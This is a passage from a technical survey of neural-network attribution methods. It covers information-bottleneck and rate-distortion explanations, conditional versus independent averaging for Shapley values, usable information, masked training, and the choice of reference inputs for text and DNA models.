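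*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) explains that the choice of layer involves a trade-off. Late layers have few locations, so their maps are blurry. In early layers, the independent Gaussian is a poor approximation and 𝓛_I badly overestimates the information, so the program removes too much. When Zhang, Li and colleagues moved the bottleneck of a VGG-16 towards the input, the object that determined the prediction, a broom, gradually disappeared from the map.

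Their alternative, InputIBA, first runs IBA on a deep layer. It then trains a generative model to find an input mask g that produces the same deep features, and uses g as prior knowledge when it optimises a final mask a on the pixels. The cost of a pixel becomes

$$D = \ln\frac{1 - ga}{1 - a} + \frac{(1 - a)^2 + r^2(a - ga)^2}{2(1 - ga)^2} - \frac{1}{2}$$

With g = 0, this is the earlier formula. With g = 1, it is 0 for every value of a below 1, so a pixel that the prior marks as relevant passes through without adding to the measured information. The reference distribution now depends on the image, which breaks the condition for the upper bound, and a value of zero no longer means that the pixel provides no information.

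InputIBA nevertheless located objects more precisely than IBA or IG. On a measure of how much attribution falls inside the object's bounding box, InputIBA scored 0.476, IBA 0.356 and IG 0.155. In a retraining test on small photographs, removing pixels in the order IG ranked them did not reduce accuracy until 70% were gone, while IBA and InputIBA did identify important pixels. Part of IG's failure may come from the leak that Rong and colleagues described, in which the positions of the removed pixels reveal the class to the retrained model.

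Choosing a layer is harder in transformers, because attention mixes information between positions. In *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers*, Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2020) applied IBA to the language model BERT, usually after the ninth of its twelve layers. They deleted the 11% of tokens (words or pieces of words) with the highest scores and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. On film reviews it fell by 0.229 with IBA and 0.090 with IG. IBA produced the larger fall in four of the five comparisons. The exception was news articles, where the fall was 0.029 with IBA and 0.036 with IG. By the ninth layer, other positions can hold information about a word, so zero bits at the word's own position does not show that the model did not need it.

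In *Comprehensive Information Bottleneck for Unveiling Universal Attribution to Interpret Vision Transformers*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2025) object that a bottleneck in a single layer neglects evidence elsewhere in the network. They bound the information in several layers together and claim to guarantee that the discarded activations are unnecessary in each of them. This makes the explanation less dependent on the choice of layer, but the network may still use activations that are unnecessary.

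### Keeping the fewest features

A year before IBA, Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, had proposed a related method that works on the input itself. They keep a set S of features at their values in x and draw the others at random from a reference distribution 𝒱. If y is the resulting input and Φ the classifier's score, the distortion is

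$$D(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\Phi(x) - \Phi(y)\bigr)^2\right]$$

The relevant features are the smallest set that keeps the distortion below a limit ε:

$$R(\epsilon) = \min\{|S| : D(S) \le \epsilon\}$$

The terms come from the theory of lossy compression, where the rate is the length of the compressed description and the distortion is the error after decompression.

Two small classifiers show which features the definition selects. Each takes two binary features, and the input is (1, 1). The AND classifier outputs 1 if both features are 1, and the OR classifier outputs 1 if at least one is. The distortions below use a reference in which each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability.

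| Features kept | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0 | 0 |
| One | 0.25 | 0 |
| Neither | 0.375 | 0.125 |

Preserving the output exactly requires both features for AND but only one for OR. In the OR case either feature will do, as with the two dogs in the photograph. Unlike Shapley values, the definition can't divide the credit equally between the two features.

The result also depends on the reference distribution. If each feature were 1 in 99% of random draws, discarding both features would cause a distortion of only 0.00995 for AND. With a limit of 0.01, neither feature would count as relevant, because random values almost always give the same output. A feature is relevant only if replacing it with typical values would distort the output beyond the limit, so choosing 𝒱 is the same kind of decision as choosing a baseline.

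Unlike a neutral average, the distortion also depends on how much the output varies. It equals half the squared error of the average output plus half the output's variance. Suppose Φ(x) is 0.5, and the random inputs score 0 half the time and 1 the other half. Their average score equals Φ(x), but the distortion is still 0.125. A set of confidently classified digits that is neutral only on average would therefore fail this test.

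Macdonald and colleagues prove that the smallest set is extremely hard to find. Even an efficient method that is guaranteed to come meaningfully closer to it than keeping every feature would imply P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. They therefore allow partial relevance and minimise

$$D(s) + \lambda \sum_i s_i, \qquad y = s\,x + (1 - s)\,n$$

where n is a random draw from 𝒱, each sᵢ lies between 0 and 1, and λ sets the price of relevance. The mixture has the same form as in IBA, but the cost is different. Letting a feature through completely costs λ here, whereas the KL term in IBA grows without limit as a approaches 1. The rate in this version counts features, so an unusual value costs no more than an average one.

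For 𝒱 they used Gaussian noise with statistics from the training data. On an image of a handwritten six, the method highlighted the area at the top that distinguishes a six from a zero or an eight. They then tested several methods on 50 images per dataset, starting from random inputs and restoring the most relevant pixels first. Their method reduced the distortion fastest on MNIST, but on the colour photographs of STL-10 it did so only for the first pixels restored. The test favours their method because it approximates the same rate-distortion function that the method optimises, much as Tan's test favours the maximum entropy baseline.

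*A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* (2021) extends the method to other representations of the input and applies it to images, audio and simulations of urban environments. *The Mathematics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) notes that the noise can follow distributions closer to the data. Such noise should produce more familiar inputs, but it can also restore evidence, as inpainting does.

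### Images with captions

Many recent bottleneck methods explain CLIP, a model that turns images and captions into vectors and compares them. CLIP has no class label to preserve, so *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution* (2023) uses the caption as the target when explaining the image, and the image as the target when explaining the caption. Its method, M2IB, searches for a noisy version of the input being explained that still has high mutual information with the target's vector.

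Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability*, criticise this approach for its random noise and its sensitivity to β. They add that KL scores are never negative, so they cannot show that a feature counts against the match. Their method, NIB, multiplies all activations z in a layer by the same number λ and lets the noise shrink to zero. If S is the similarity between image and caption, the score of location i is

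$$A_i = \sum_c z_{ic} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S(\lambda z)}{\partial (\lambda z_{ic})}\,d\lambda$$

where c runs over the channels. This is IG in a hidden layer with a baseline of zeros. Removing the noise has brought back a fixed baseline, and the information measure has gone with it. Without noise, a copy of z at 1% of its strength contains as much information as z itself, because multiplying by 100 recovers it. The bottleneck stays fully open until λ reaches exactly 0.

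NIB did better than M2IB in most of Zhu and colleagues' own tests. In one, they removed the less relevant parts of a caption and measured how much similarity fell, with a smaller drop being better. On ImageNet, M2IB scored 2.60 and NIB scored 0.42 at its usual ninth layer. NIB scored 2.42 at the sixth layer, so nearly all of its advantage in this test depends on the choice of layer.

A later comparison contradicts some of these results. On text from Conceptual Captions, Zhu and colleagues report 1.71 for M2IB and 0.27 for NIB, while Huang, Liu and Jiao (2026), in *TIB*, report 0.90 for M2IB and 1.13 for NIB. The samples of captions may differ, but that should not reverse the order of the methods.

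Huang and colleagues study captions that do not match the image. A bottleneck that must preserve information about the caption will highlight something even if the image shows nothing the caption describes, which they call a forced explanation. Their method learns a noise level σ(x) for each input, and inputs with more noise have less influence on the fit. Mismatched pairs got higher noise levels on average. In a test with marked objects, the overlap between the explanation and the correct region was low for every method. With accurate captions, it was 16.3% for their method, 14.2% for M2IB and 12.0% for NIB. With altered captions, it was 11.8%, 8.7% and 7.1%. The noise no longer matches the mean and variance of the activations, so each input again has its own reference.

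Bottlenecks measure how much information gets through, but not what kind. The survey *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026) contrasts them with partial information decomposition, which separates information that two sources share, information that only one of them has, and information that appears only when they are combined. This would distinguish the OR classifier, where either feature is enough, from the AND classifier, where both are needed.

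For generative language models, *Noiser* (2025) scores tokens using input perturbations of limited size. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) removes the information in a token by letting it take any value in the vocabulary. *VIB-Probe* (2026) applies a bottleneck to the outputs of attention heads in vision-language models, but uses it to detect hallucinations.

*From independent patches to coordinated attention* (2026) puts bottlenecks on the attention layers of a vision transformer during training. The model never runs without them, so it neither needs nor uses the information they block. However, the explanation applies only to a model trained this way, not to an existing network.

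## Can absence be averaged over or trained into the model?

Another way to remove a feature is to average the model's output over the values the feature might have had. The user no longer has to pick a replacement value, but still has to pick a distribution to average over. A developer can also train a model on incomplete inputs, so that it learns what to predict when a feature is missing.

### Conditional averaging

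Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, describe 26 explanation methods that all work by removing features from a model's input. They argue for removing features by averaging over their conditional distribution. If S is the set of features that stay, the output without the others is

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

Suppose a model predicts the risk of a disease from age and blood pressure. For a 70-year-old whose blood pressure is missing, v(S) is the average prediction for 70-year-olds. When both features are missing, v(S) is the average prediction for all patients, which is also the reference in Expected Gradients. If the model's probabilities are right on average, this average equals the class prior.

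The argument for conditional averaging comes from the laws of probability. The risk for a 70-year-old must equal the average of the risks for 70-year-olds at each blood pressure, weighted by how common that blood pressure is at 70. For a given model and distribution of inputs, the conditional average is the only prediction from partial information that satisfies this rule. Covert and colleagues prove this for classification and regression.

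A fixed baseline satisfies the rule too, but only for a distribution in which every feature always has its baseline value. Using a black baseline therefore means assuming that all images are black. Blurring does not satisfy the rule for any distribution, because the output still depends on the pixels that blurring is supposed to remove.

### The link to mutual information

Suppose the model is ideal, meaning that f(x) gives the true class probabilities for every input. Conditional averaging then gives the true class probabilities for every partial input as well, so v(S) equals p(y | x_S). The average log loss is H(Y), the entropy of the class prior, when the model sees no features. When it sees the features in S, the loss is H(Y | X_S), the uncertainty that remains. The difference is

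$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(Y \mid X_S)}{p(Y)}\right] = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X_S) = I(Y; X_S)$$

so the expected drop in log loss from seeing a set of features is exactly their mutual information with the label.

In the earlier example of a symptom that carries a 50% risk of a disease, seeing the symptom lowers an ideal model's average log loss from 0.081 bits to 0.02 bits. The drop of 0.061 bits matches the mutual information.

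Real models are not ideal, so the drop in log loss can differ from the mutual information. Covert and colleagues also give a version that works for any model. It measures information about the model's output instead of the true label. Let Z be a label drawn at random from the probabilities f(X). With conditional averaging, the expected drop in log loss for predicting Z equals I(Z; X_S). For example, a model that diagnoses patients mainly by the name of their hospital may be inaccurate, but the name still carries most of the information about the model's output.

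### Two copies of a coin

An example with correlated features shows what conditional averaging measures. Let the label Y be a fair coin toss, 0 or 1, and let the two features be X₁ = X₂ = Y. Each feature has 1 bit of mutual information with the label, and so does the pair.

Removing X₂ by conditional averaging loses 0 bits, because X₁ still determines the label. Removing X₁ alone also loses 0 bits, but removing both loses 1 bit. A method that removes one feature at a time would therefore assign zero importance to both. Shapley values avoid this because they also count what each feature adds when the other is absent, so each feature gets half a bit.

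Independent averaging instead draws the removed features from the data without regard to the features that stay. If X₁ = 1 and X₂ comes from another coin toss, half of the inputs are (1, 0), which never occurs in the data. The result depends on what the model does with these impossible inputs. In the table, f is a model's probability that Y = 1. All three models predict every real case perfectly.

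| Model | Loss from removing X₁, independent | Loss from removing X₂, independent | Loss from removing either one, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| f = x₁ | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| f = (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 0.42 bits | 0.42 bits | 0 bits |
| f = x₁x₂ | 0.5 bits | 0.5 bits | 0 bits |

Unlike conditional averaging, independent averaging distinguishes these models and correctly shows that the first does not depend on X₂. But it can do so only by using the models' outputs for (0, 1) and (1, 0), which the training data did not constrain.

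### The case for conditional averaging

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, argue that a model's output on impossible inputs is unreliable and should not affect an explanation. Such inputs arise easily in tables of personal data. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives the example of a census record that combines "never married" with "husband".

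Frye and colleagues tested the effect on artificial data with a known correct explanation. Each data point had 20 features. In 99% of the points, all 20 were noisy copies of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the outliers, the first five features were copies of the opposite value. A standard outlier detector classified every point correctly, so a correct explanation of an outlier should score its first five features highest.

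With independent averaging, about a quarter of the explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest. Conditional averaging made far fewer errors. Independent averaging often fills in the missing values of a point built around 0 with values from a point built around 1, and the mixture is an outlier. The detector correctly flags it, so the error comes from the averaging, not the model. However, the conditional averages here were unusually accurate because Frye and colleagues could sample from the exact distribution that generated the data.

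Another of their experiments used census records of about 49,000 people. They trained a network to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, then trained it further with a penalty for changing its output when only the person's recorded sex changed. The new network was as accurate as the original and made the same prediction for over 98.5% of people. The importance of sex fell to zero under independent averaging, whereas conditional averaging produced similar explanations for the two networks.

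Frye and colleagues say the second network has a hidden dependence on sex. It hardly uses the recorded sex, so a score of zero is correct for that input. But it can infer sex from other features, such as "husband" or "wife", and independent averaging would not reveal this to someone checking for discrimination. Conditional averaging reveals a link but can't show its cause. If men and women work different hours, it also gives sex a nonzero score in a model that uses only working hours.

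Their best evidence about what conditional averaging measures comes from a drug-use dataset with ten yes-or-no features and LSD use as the label. They trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 possible feature sets and calculated how much accuracy each feature added on average. The results agreed with the Shapley values of a single model under conditional averaging. The conditional Shapley values therefore show which features in the data predict the label, as the mutual information result would suggest.

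### The case for independent averaging

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that an explanation should show which inputs cause the model's output. They distinguish the real properties of a person or object from the numbers someone enters into the program. A person's height and weight are related in the world, but one can enter any height without changing the weight. To find the effect of one input, we should set it and leave the others as they would otherwise be:

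$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid \mathrm{do}(X_S = x_S)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

The do on the left means setting the features in S rather than observing them. On the right, X_S̄ stands for the removed features, which keep their usual joint distribution. Independent averaging therefore preserves the relationships among the removed features and breaks only their relationship with the features that stay. The formula requires no knowledge of causes in the outside world, because a program's inputs always cause its output.

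Their main example is the first model in the table, f = x₁, with two identical features. At the input (1, 1), the output is 1 and the average output is 0.5. Conditional averaging gives each feature a Shapley value of 0.25, although the model never uses x₂. Independent averaging gives 0.5 to x₁ and 0 to x₂. Conditional averaging therefore undermines a usual argument for Shapley values, that a feature the model ignores gets no credit.

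Janzing and colleagues criticize SHAP, the widely used software from Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper. The theory behind SHAP used conditional averaging, which the software approximated with independent averaging, a method that was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues conclude that the approximation was right and that attempts to improve it were a mistake.

Their experiments add little to this argument because the test is circular. They tested linear models and took the correct attribution of a feature to be its weight times its distance from its mean. Independent averaging came closer to this standard on both artificial data and smartphone sensor data, but for a linear model it computes exactly this quantity.

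Independent averaging is the right choice for finding out how the model would respond to a different feature value, provided its outputs for unusual combinations of values are meaningful. Conditional averaging suits the question of what a feature reveals about the prediction. Covert and colleagues prefer conditional averaging in general, but accept that independent averaging may be better for studying a model's mechanism. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) proposes a compromise, JBshap, based on axioms that take both the model and the data distribution into account.

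Neither method shows what causes the label in the outside world. *Null importance* (2026) defines a feature's causal relevance as the largest change in the distribution of Y that setting the feature to different values can produce. Suppose the two identical features are laboratory tests that always detect a disease. Each has up to 1 bit of information about the disease, and a model may rely entirely on one of them. But changing a test result does not make anyone ill, so the causal relevance of both is zero. *cc-Shapley* (2026) points out that conditional averages of the label are fairly easy to learn from data, while the effects of interventions are generally harder to obtain.

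### Learning the conditional average

The simplest way to compute a conditional average is to find all the data points that match the features in S. This works for ten yes-or-no features, but hardly any two photographs share even a few dozen exact pixel values. One alternative is to fill in the missing features many times with a generative model and average the resulting outputs. A single inpainted photograph is one draw from such a model, so conditional averaging can restore evidence about the class just as inpainting does.

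Frye and colleagues compare a generative model with a simpler alternative, a second model that learns the averages directly. This surrogate model, g, sees only some of the features and tries to predict the original model's output on the complete input:

$$\min_g \; \mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(X) - g(X_S))^2\bigr]$$

Many complete inputs can share the same visible features, and f gives different outputs for them. Under squared error, the best single prediction is the average of these outputs, so a perfect surrogate returns the conditional average. The table gives each method's squared error on new data, where lower is better.

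| Data | Independent averaging | Generative model | Surrogate | Exact conditional average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 | 0.0436 |
| Abalone (age of shellfish) | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 | Not available |
| Census | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 | Not available |
| MNIST | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 | Not available |

The error cannot reach zero because a subset of the features never fully determines the model's output on all of them. The comparison favours the surrogate because it was trained on this same measure. However, on the drug data, where the exact answer is available, the surrogate is nearly optimal. It also needed about a tenth as many model runs as the generative approach to reach the same precision.

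### The null input

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) uses a null input, ∅, to measure how much information a limited observer can extract. Unlike a baseline, ∅ is not one of the possible inputs.

Mutual information assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. An encrypted message has as much mutual information with the sender's plans as the original text does, because such an observer could decrypt it. To most readers the encrypted message is useless. Xu, Zhao and colleagues therefore restrict the observer to a family of models 𝒱, such as all networks of a certain design, and compare the lowest log loss the family can achieve with and without the input:

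$$I_{\mathcal V}(X \to Y) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log_2 f[\varnothing](Y)\bigr] - \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\bigr]$$

Here inf means the lowest value that models in the family can reach or approach. If the family contains every possible function, this usable information equals the mutual information. Otherwise it can be smaller, and processing can increase it, as decryption does for a human reader.

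The definition requires the family to include models whose output doesn't depend on the input. If a model in the family can output certain probabilities, the family must also contain a model that outputs them for every input, including the null one. Access to an input therefore never makes the best model in the family worse, so usable information cannot be negative. Most neural networks meet this condition because setting some of their weights to zero makes their output independent of the input.

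A model that gets the same null input in every training case can only make one constant prediction, so it learns the class prior. The content of the null input does not matter. If it were a photograph of a dog, paired with labels from the whole dataset, the model would still learn the class prior. Training makes the null input uninformative, whereas a black image that the model was not trained on is neutral only if the model's response to it happens to be neutral.

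Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, use an empty string as the null input for text. They fine-tune one copy of a language model, g′, on the real texts and another, g, on the empty string with the same labels. The pointwise information in a single text x about its label y is

$$\mathrm{PVI}(x \to y) = -\log_2 g[\varnothing](y) + \log_2 g'[x](y)$$

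Pointwise information is the gain in the correct class's log probability over the class prior. Suppose a disease has a prior of 1% and a symptom raises a patient's predicted risk to 50%. The pointwise information is log₂(0.5/0.01) = 5.64 bits if the patient is ill and log₂(0.5/0.99) = −0.99 bits if the patient is healthy. The second value is negative because the symptom made the correct answer less likely. The average over these equally likely outcomes is 2.33 bits, which is the divergence of the prediction from the class prior.

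Negative values can help find errors in a dataset. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained BERT to judge whether sentences are grammatical, and found that some of the sentences with very low scores were mislabeled. The lowest score, −4.6 bits, went to "Wash you!", which is labeled "ungrammatical". The model given the sentence assigned this label about 1/25 of the probability that the model given the empty string did. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses the same definitions and also describes the null input as uninformative about Y.

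Usable information can also show which attributes of the input matter. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that 50 potentially offensive words contained most of the information BERT could use in a hate speech dataset. Such results describe what a family of models can learn from the data rather than explain one particular model, since g and g′ are separate models with different weights.

The restriction to a family of models also affects conditional averaging in practice. Suppose X₂ is an encrypted copy of X₁, the result of the coin toss. Removing X₁ loses 0 bits of mutual information, because X₂ still determines the label. But a surrogate that cannot break the encryption would predict 50% from X₂ alone, so the measured loss would be 1 bit. A trained surrogate's scores are therefore closer to usable information than to mutual information.

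### Training a model on masks

A single model can learn to handle both complete and partial inputs. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) illustrates why this may be necessary. Suppose a developer fine-tunes BERT to judge whether single words are positive or negative, then explains a prediction by replacing the word with BERT's mask symbol. The symbol never appeared in the fine-tuning data, so the model's response to it depends largely on the model's earlier training, its settings and the random numbers that initialised it. The explanation therefore compares the model's response to each word with an arbitrary response.

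To make models robust to missing tokens, Hase and colleagues add a masked copy of every text to the training data. Each copy keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens and has the same label as the original. On six datasets, this lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average and made the models much more robust to missing tokens. They also compared five ways of removing tokens and found that training on masked texts helped much more than choosing a better replacement did.

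With enough data and a flexible model, training of this kind leads to conditional averaging, because the log loss is lowest when the model predicts the true class probabilities given the visible features. As Covert and colleagues stress, this holds only if the program chooses the masks independently of the input and label. If the program always hid the dog in photographs of dogs, the model would learn that a gap in the middle means "dog", a leak much like the one Rong and colleagues found in retraining tests.

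The mask also needs a value that does not occur in the data. Suppose a single pixel is black or white with equal probability, black pixels are labelled "dark" and white ones "bright", and training masks half of the inputs by making the pixel black. A quarter of the inputs are then unmasked black pixels, a quarter are masked black pixels and a quarter are masked white pixels. The best prediction for a black input is therefore a 2/3 probability of "dark", which is wrong both for a real black pixel and for a missing one. Frye and colleagues avoid this by using −1, a value that never appears in their data. The model can then learn to predict "dark" with probability 1/2 for a missing pixel and 1 for a black one.

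Masked training gives a good reference only for the masks it includes. Hase and colleagues add masked copies that keep at least 5% of the tokens, so a developer who wants the model to output the class prior for fully masked text should also include fully masked texts in training. Masked training also suits Shapley values and deletion tests better than IG, because IG's path passes through partly masked values that do not appear in training.

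### Is it still the same model?

The main objection to these methods is that they may explain a different model from the one people use. Hase and colleagues admit that training on masked inputs produces a different model. They also note that when replacing a feature lowers an ordinary model's confidence, the replacement undoubtedly caused the drop. They retrain because people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, not its random initialization.

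Retraining can change which features a model uses. If two features are identical, an ordinary model can ignore X₂ and still predict perfectly. After training on masked inputs, it has to use X₂ whenever X₁ is missing, so an explanation that credits X₂ may be correct for the retrained model but wrong for the original. A small loss of accuracy is weak evidence about whether this has happened. Frye's two census networks had the same accuracy and agreed on over 98.5% of people, but they used the recorded sex very differently.

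A surrogate learns from the original model's outputs, including its mistakes, without changing that model. Suppose a model predicts an average risk of 3% for a disease that affects 1% of people. With every feature missing, a surrogate for this model gives 3%, while a model trained on the true labels gives 1%. The 3% is the better reference for explaining why the original model gave a patient a high risk, because it is that model's average prediction.

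A surrogate can still misrepresent the original model if it learns the averages poorly. Giving the surrogate complete inputs is a partial check, since it should then reproduce the original model's outputs. But even a perfect surrogate has the same limitation as conditional averaging. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal in real data, the models f = x₁ and f = x₂ have identical surrogates, so no explanation based on a surrogate can show which feature the original model uses.

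The objection largely disappears if developers train a model on masked inputs from the start and deploy it, because the explained model is then the one people use. It is harder to avoid for a model already in use. Hase and colleagues raise it against EVAL-X, which trains a separate model just to test explanations, because the results may not show whether an explanation is faithful to the original model. Independent averaging is a more direct way to find out which inputs an existing model uses, although it creates impossible inputs.

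## How is a reference chosen for text, DNA, medical data and tables?

A grey pixel may carry information, but real pixels can at least be grey. Two words or two DNA letters have no value between them, a zero in a medical recording can be a symptom, and the columns of a table rarely share a scale. Researchers have developed different references for each of these kinds of data.

### Text

A language model turns each token of a text into a list of numbers called an embedding. IG works on embeddings because a program can move gradually from one embedding to another. The baseline is usually as long as the input text and has the same uninformative embedding at every position.

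Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a zero vector as the baseline for text. It matches no word, but they argue that training leaves unimportant words with short embeddings, so a zero vector represents no importance. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020), however, reports no clear pattern in IG's attributions for a question-answering model and suggests that the zero baseline may be the cause. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports that IG from zero distorts explanations of large language models because part of the path lies outside the training distribution. Neither result separates the effect of the baseline from that of the path.

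Other references are real tokens or averages, which differ in what the model learned about them. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) lists the average embedding, the unknown token and the mask token as alternatives to zero. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, course notes on language models, adds padding tokens and random text, and tells students to justify whichever they choose.

| Reference | Did the model meet it in training? | What it may signal to the model |
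|---|---|---|
| Zero vector | No | Nothing definite |
| Average embedding | No | A blend of all words |
| Padding token | Usually only at positions the model ignores | Depends on its embedding |
| Unknown token | Yes, in place of words outside the vocabulary | A rare or misspelt word |
| Mask token | Yes in BERT and similar models, no in GPT-type models | A word to guess from its context |
| End-of-sequence token | Yes | The text is over |

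*Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) argues for using the mask token as the baseline instead of padding, because the mask token is trained to stand in for any word. Training doesn't determine where the padding embedding lies, so it could be close to some words and far from others. IG multiplies by the difference between the input and the baseline, so words near the padding embedding would tend to get small scores.

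In *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024) compared the two by measuring a model's output for texts made up entirely of one token.

| Text consists of | 1 token | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask tokens | 1.36 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Padding tokens | 1.40 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.12 |

Outputs above 1 cannot be probabilities. If they are differences between the logits of two classes, the model gives one class a probability of 75% for 100 padding tokens, 52% for 100 mask tokens and 80% for a single mask token. The mask token would then be close to neutral only in longer texts.

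Sinha Roy and Kundu's method, which combines the mask baseline with a path through real words, beat earlier versions of IG in most of their tests. This is weak evidence for the baseline, because the method also changes the path, and two of the three measures replace the highest-ranked words with mask tokens, which favours a mask baseline. For GPT-type models, which have no mask token, Sinha Roy and Kundu suggest zeros or padding as the baseline.

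BERT has a trained mask token, but it learned that token in sentences where most words were visible, so a text made only of masks is unlike its training data. Masked diffusion language models come closer to having a trained reference because they learn to restore text with any share of its tokens masked, from none to all. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) use the mask embedding as the IG baseline for their diffusion model, Steerling-8B. They argue that this embedding has become a learned representation of "no information at this position", and that autoregressive models, which predict each token from the ones before it, have no such baseline.

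This is a good argument for the endpoint of the path, though Madsen and colleagues, who developed the model, do not compare this endpoint with other baselines. Most of the path consists of blends of a word and a mask, which do not occur in training, although they claim that the path consists of states the model was trained on. A long prompt with every token masked is also rare in training, because each block of text gets its own random masking rate between 0 and 1. The chance that ten blocks all get a rate above 90% is one in ten billion.

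*Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares the log probability of a chosen answer with and without the prompt, so the attributions sum to the amount by which the prompt raises that log probability. If the prompt raises the probability of the answer from 1/1024 to 1/2, the attributions sum to 9 bits. This sum resembles the pointwise information of Ethayarajh and colleagues, except that both probabilities come from a single model.

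A chatbot's input also contains formatting, such as the markers that open and close the user's turn. If the baseline replaces these too, the explanation mixes the effect of the user's words with the effect of breaking the format. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026), a study of models that take both text and images, therefore keeps the formatting and replaces only the user's words, with padding or end-of-sequence tokens. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues, 2025) similarly keeps the tokens that mark the start and end of a sentence, so these get attributions of zero.

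*Real Images, Worse Judgments* uses padding as the baseline for text and a black image as the baseline for images. The model normally ignores padding, but the study leaves its attention settings unchanged, so it processes the padding as if it were text. The study also reports how the total attribution divides between image and text. That division depends on two unrelated baselines, and a dark photograph would tend to get a smaller share of the attribution because it resembles the black image.

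### DNA

A DNA model usually receives four numbers for each position, one for each of the bases A, C, G and T. The base that is present gets a 1 and the others get 0. If we read the four numbers as probabilities, their entropy is highest, at 2 bits, when each is 0.25.

A DNA reference that sets every position to a quarter of each base is unlike any input the model was trained on, because each position in a real sequence holds exactly one base and so has an entropy of 0 bits. Drawing each base at random with equal probability would produce a valid sequence, but on average half of its bases would be G or C, compared with about 40% in the human genome.

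*Genome-wide nucleotide-resolution model of single-strand break site reveals species evolutionary hierarchy* (2022) instead uses the human frequencies, (0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3), at every position. The entropy of this column is

$$-2(0.3\log_2 0.3) - 2(0.2\log_2 0.2) \approx 1.97 \text{ bits}$$

The difference from the maximum is only 0.03 bits per position, but over 1,000 positions it adds up to about 29 bits, which is easily enough for a model to tell apart sequences drawn from the human frequencies and sequences drawn from equal frequencies. The background column is still a mixture that no real position contains.

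A baseline of zeros has a different problem, which is that IG can give different scores for two models that always produce the same output. Suppose a linear model takes one position as input and gives A a weight of 1 and the other bases 0. A second model gives A a weight of 2 and the others 1, and subtracts 1 from the total. Both models give the same output for every base, but with a baseline of zeros IG gives A a score of 1 in the first and 2 in the second. With a baseline of equal probabilities, A gets 0.75 in both. Any baseline whose column sums to 1 avoids the problem, because adding a constant to all four weights then changes the outputs for the input and the baseline equally.

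*Not Just a Black Box* (2016), an early paper on DeepLIFT, solved this by normalising the first layer's weights so that an input of zeros produces the same response in that layer as the average over the four bases. Zeros then mean "any base, with equal probability", at least for that layer.

The later DeepLIFT paper, *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, reports sensible results with either background frequencies or the average over several shuffled copies of the input sequence. A shuffled copy contains the same bases as the input in random order, so every position holds a real base. Dinucleotide shuffling also preserves how often each pair of adjacent bases occurs. Some pairs are much rarer in real genomes than the frequencies of single bases would suggest, so a sequence shuffled without this restriction can look artificial.

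Shuffled references are made from the input, so any property that shuffling preserves cannot contribute to the total attribution. For example, suppose a model outputs the share of G and C in a sequence, and the input has a share of 60%. Against background frequencies with a share of 40%, each G or C gets 0.6/n and each A or T gets −0.4/n, where n is the sequence length, and the scores sum to 0.2. Every shuffled copy also has a share of 60%, so the scores sum to 0 even though the model depends only on base composition. Shuffling is therefore suited to finding motifs, the short patterns that proteins recognise, but not to testing whether a model relies on composition.

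Statistical tests in genomics have the same trade-off, because a reference that shares more with the data leaves less to be explained. *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026) traces exact dinucleotide shuffling back to 1985 and cites later work showing that random models which preserve more of the data's structure produce larger p-values. The paper itself is about evaluating attributions, and it criticises researchers for reporting how many known motifs an attribution method recovers without asking how many it would recover by chance.

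Researchers sometimes use different references for different methods in one study. *A mechanistically interpretable neural network for regulatory genomics* (2024) used ten dinucleotide-shuffled sequences for a version of DeepLIFT and zeros for IG, so any disagreement between the two sets of scores could come from the references. The review *Deep Learning and Explainable AI* (2025) finds no consensus on how to choose a reference.

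### When disease is a missing signal

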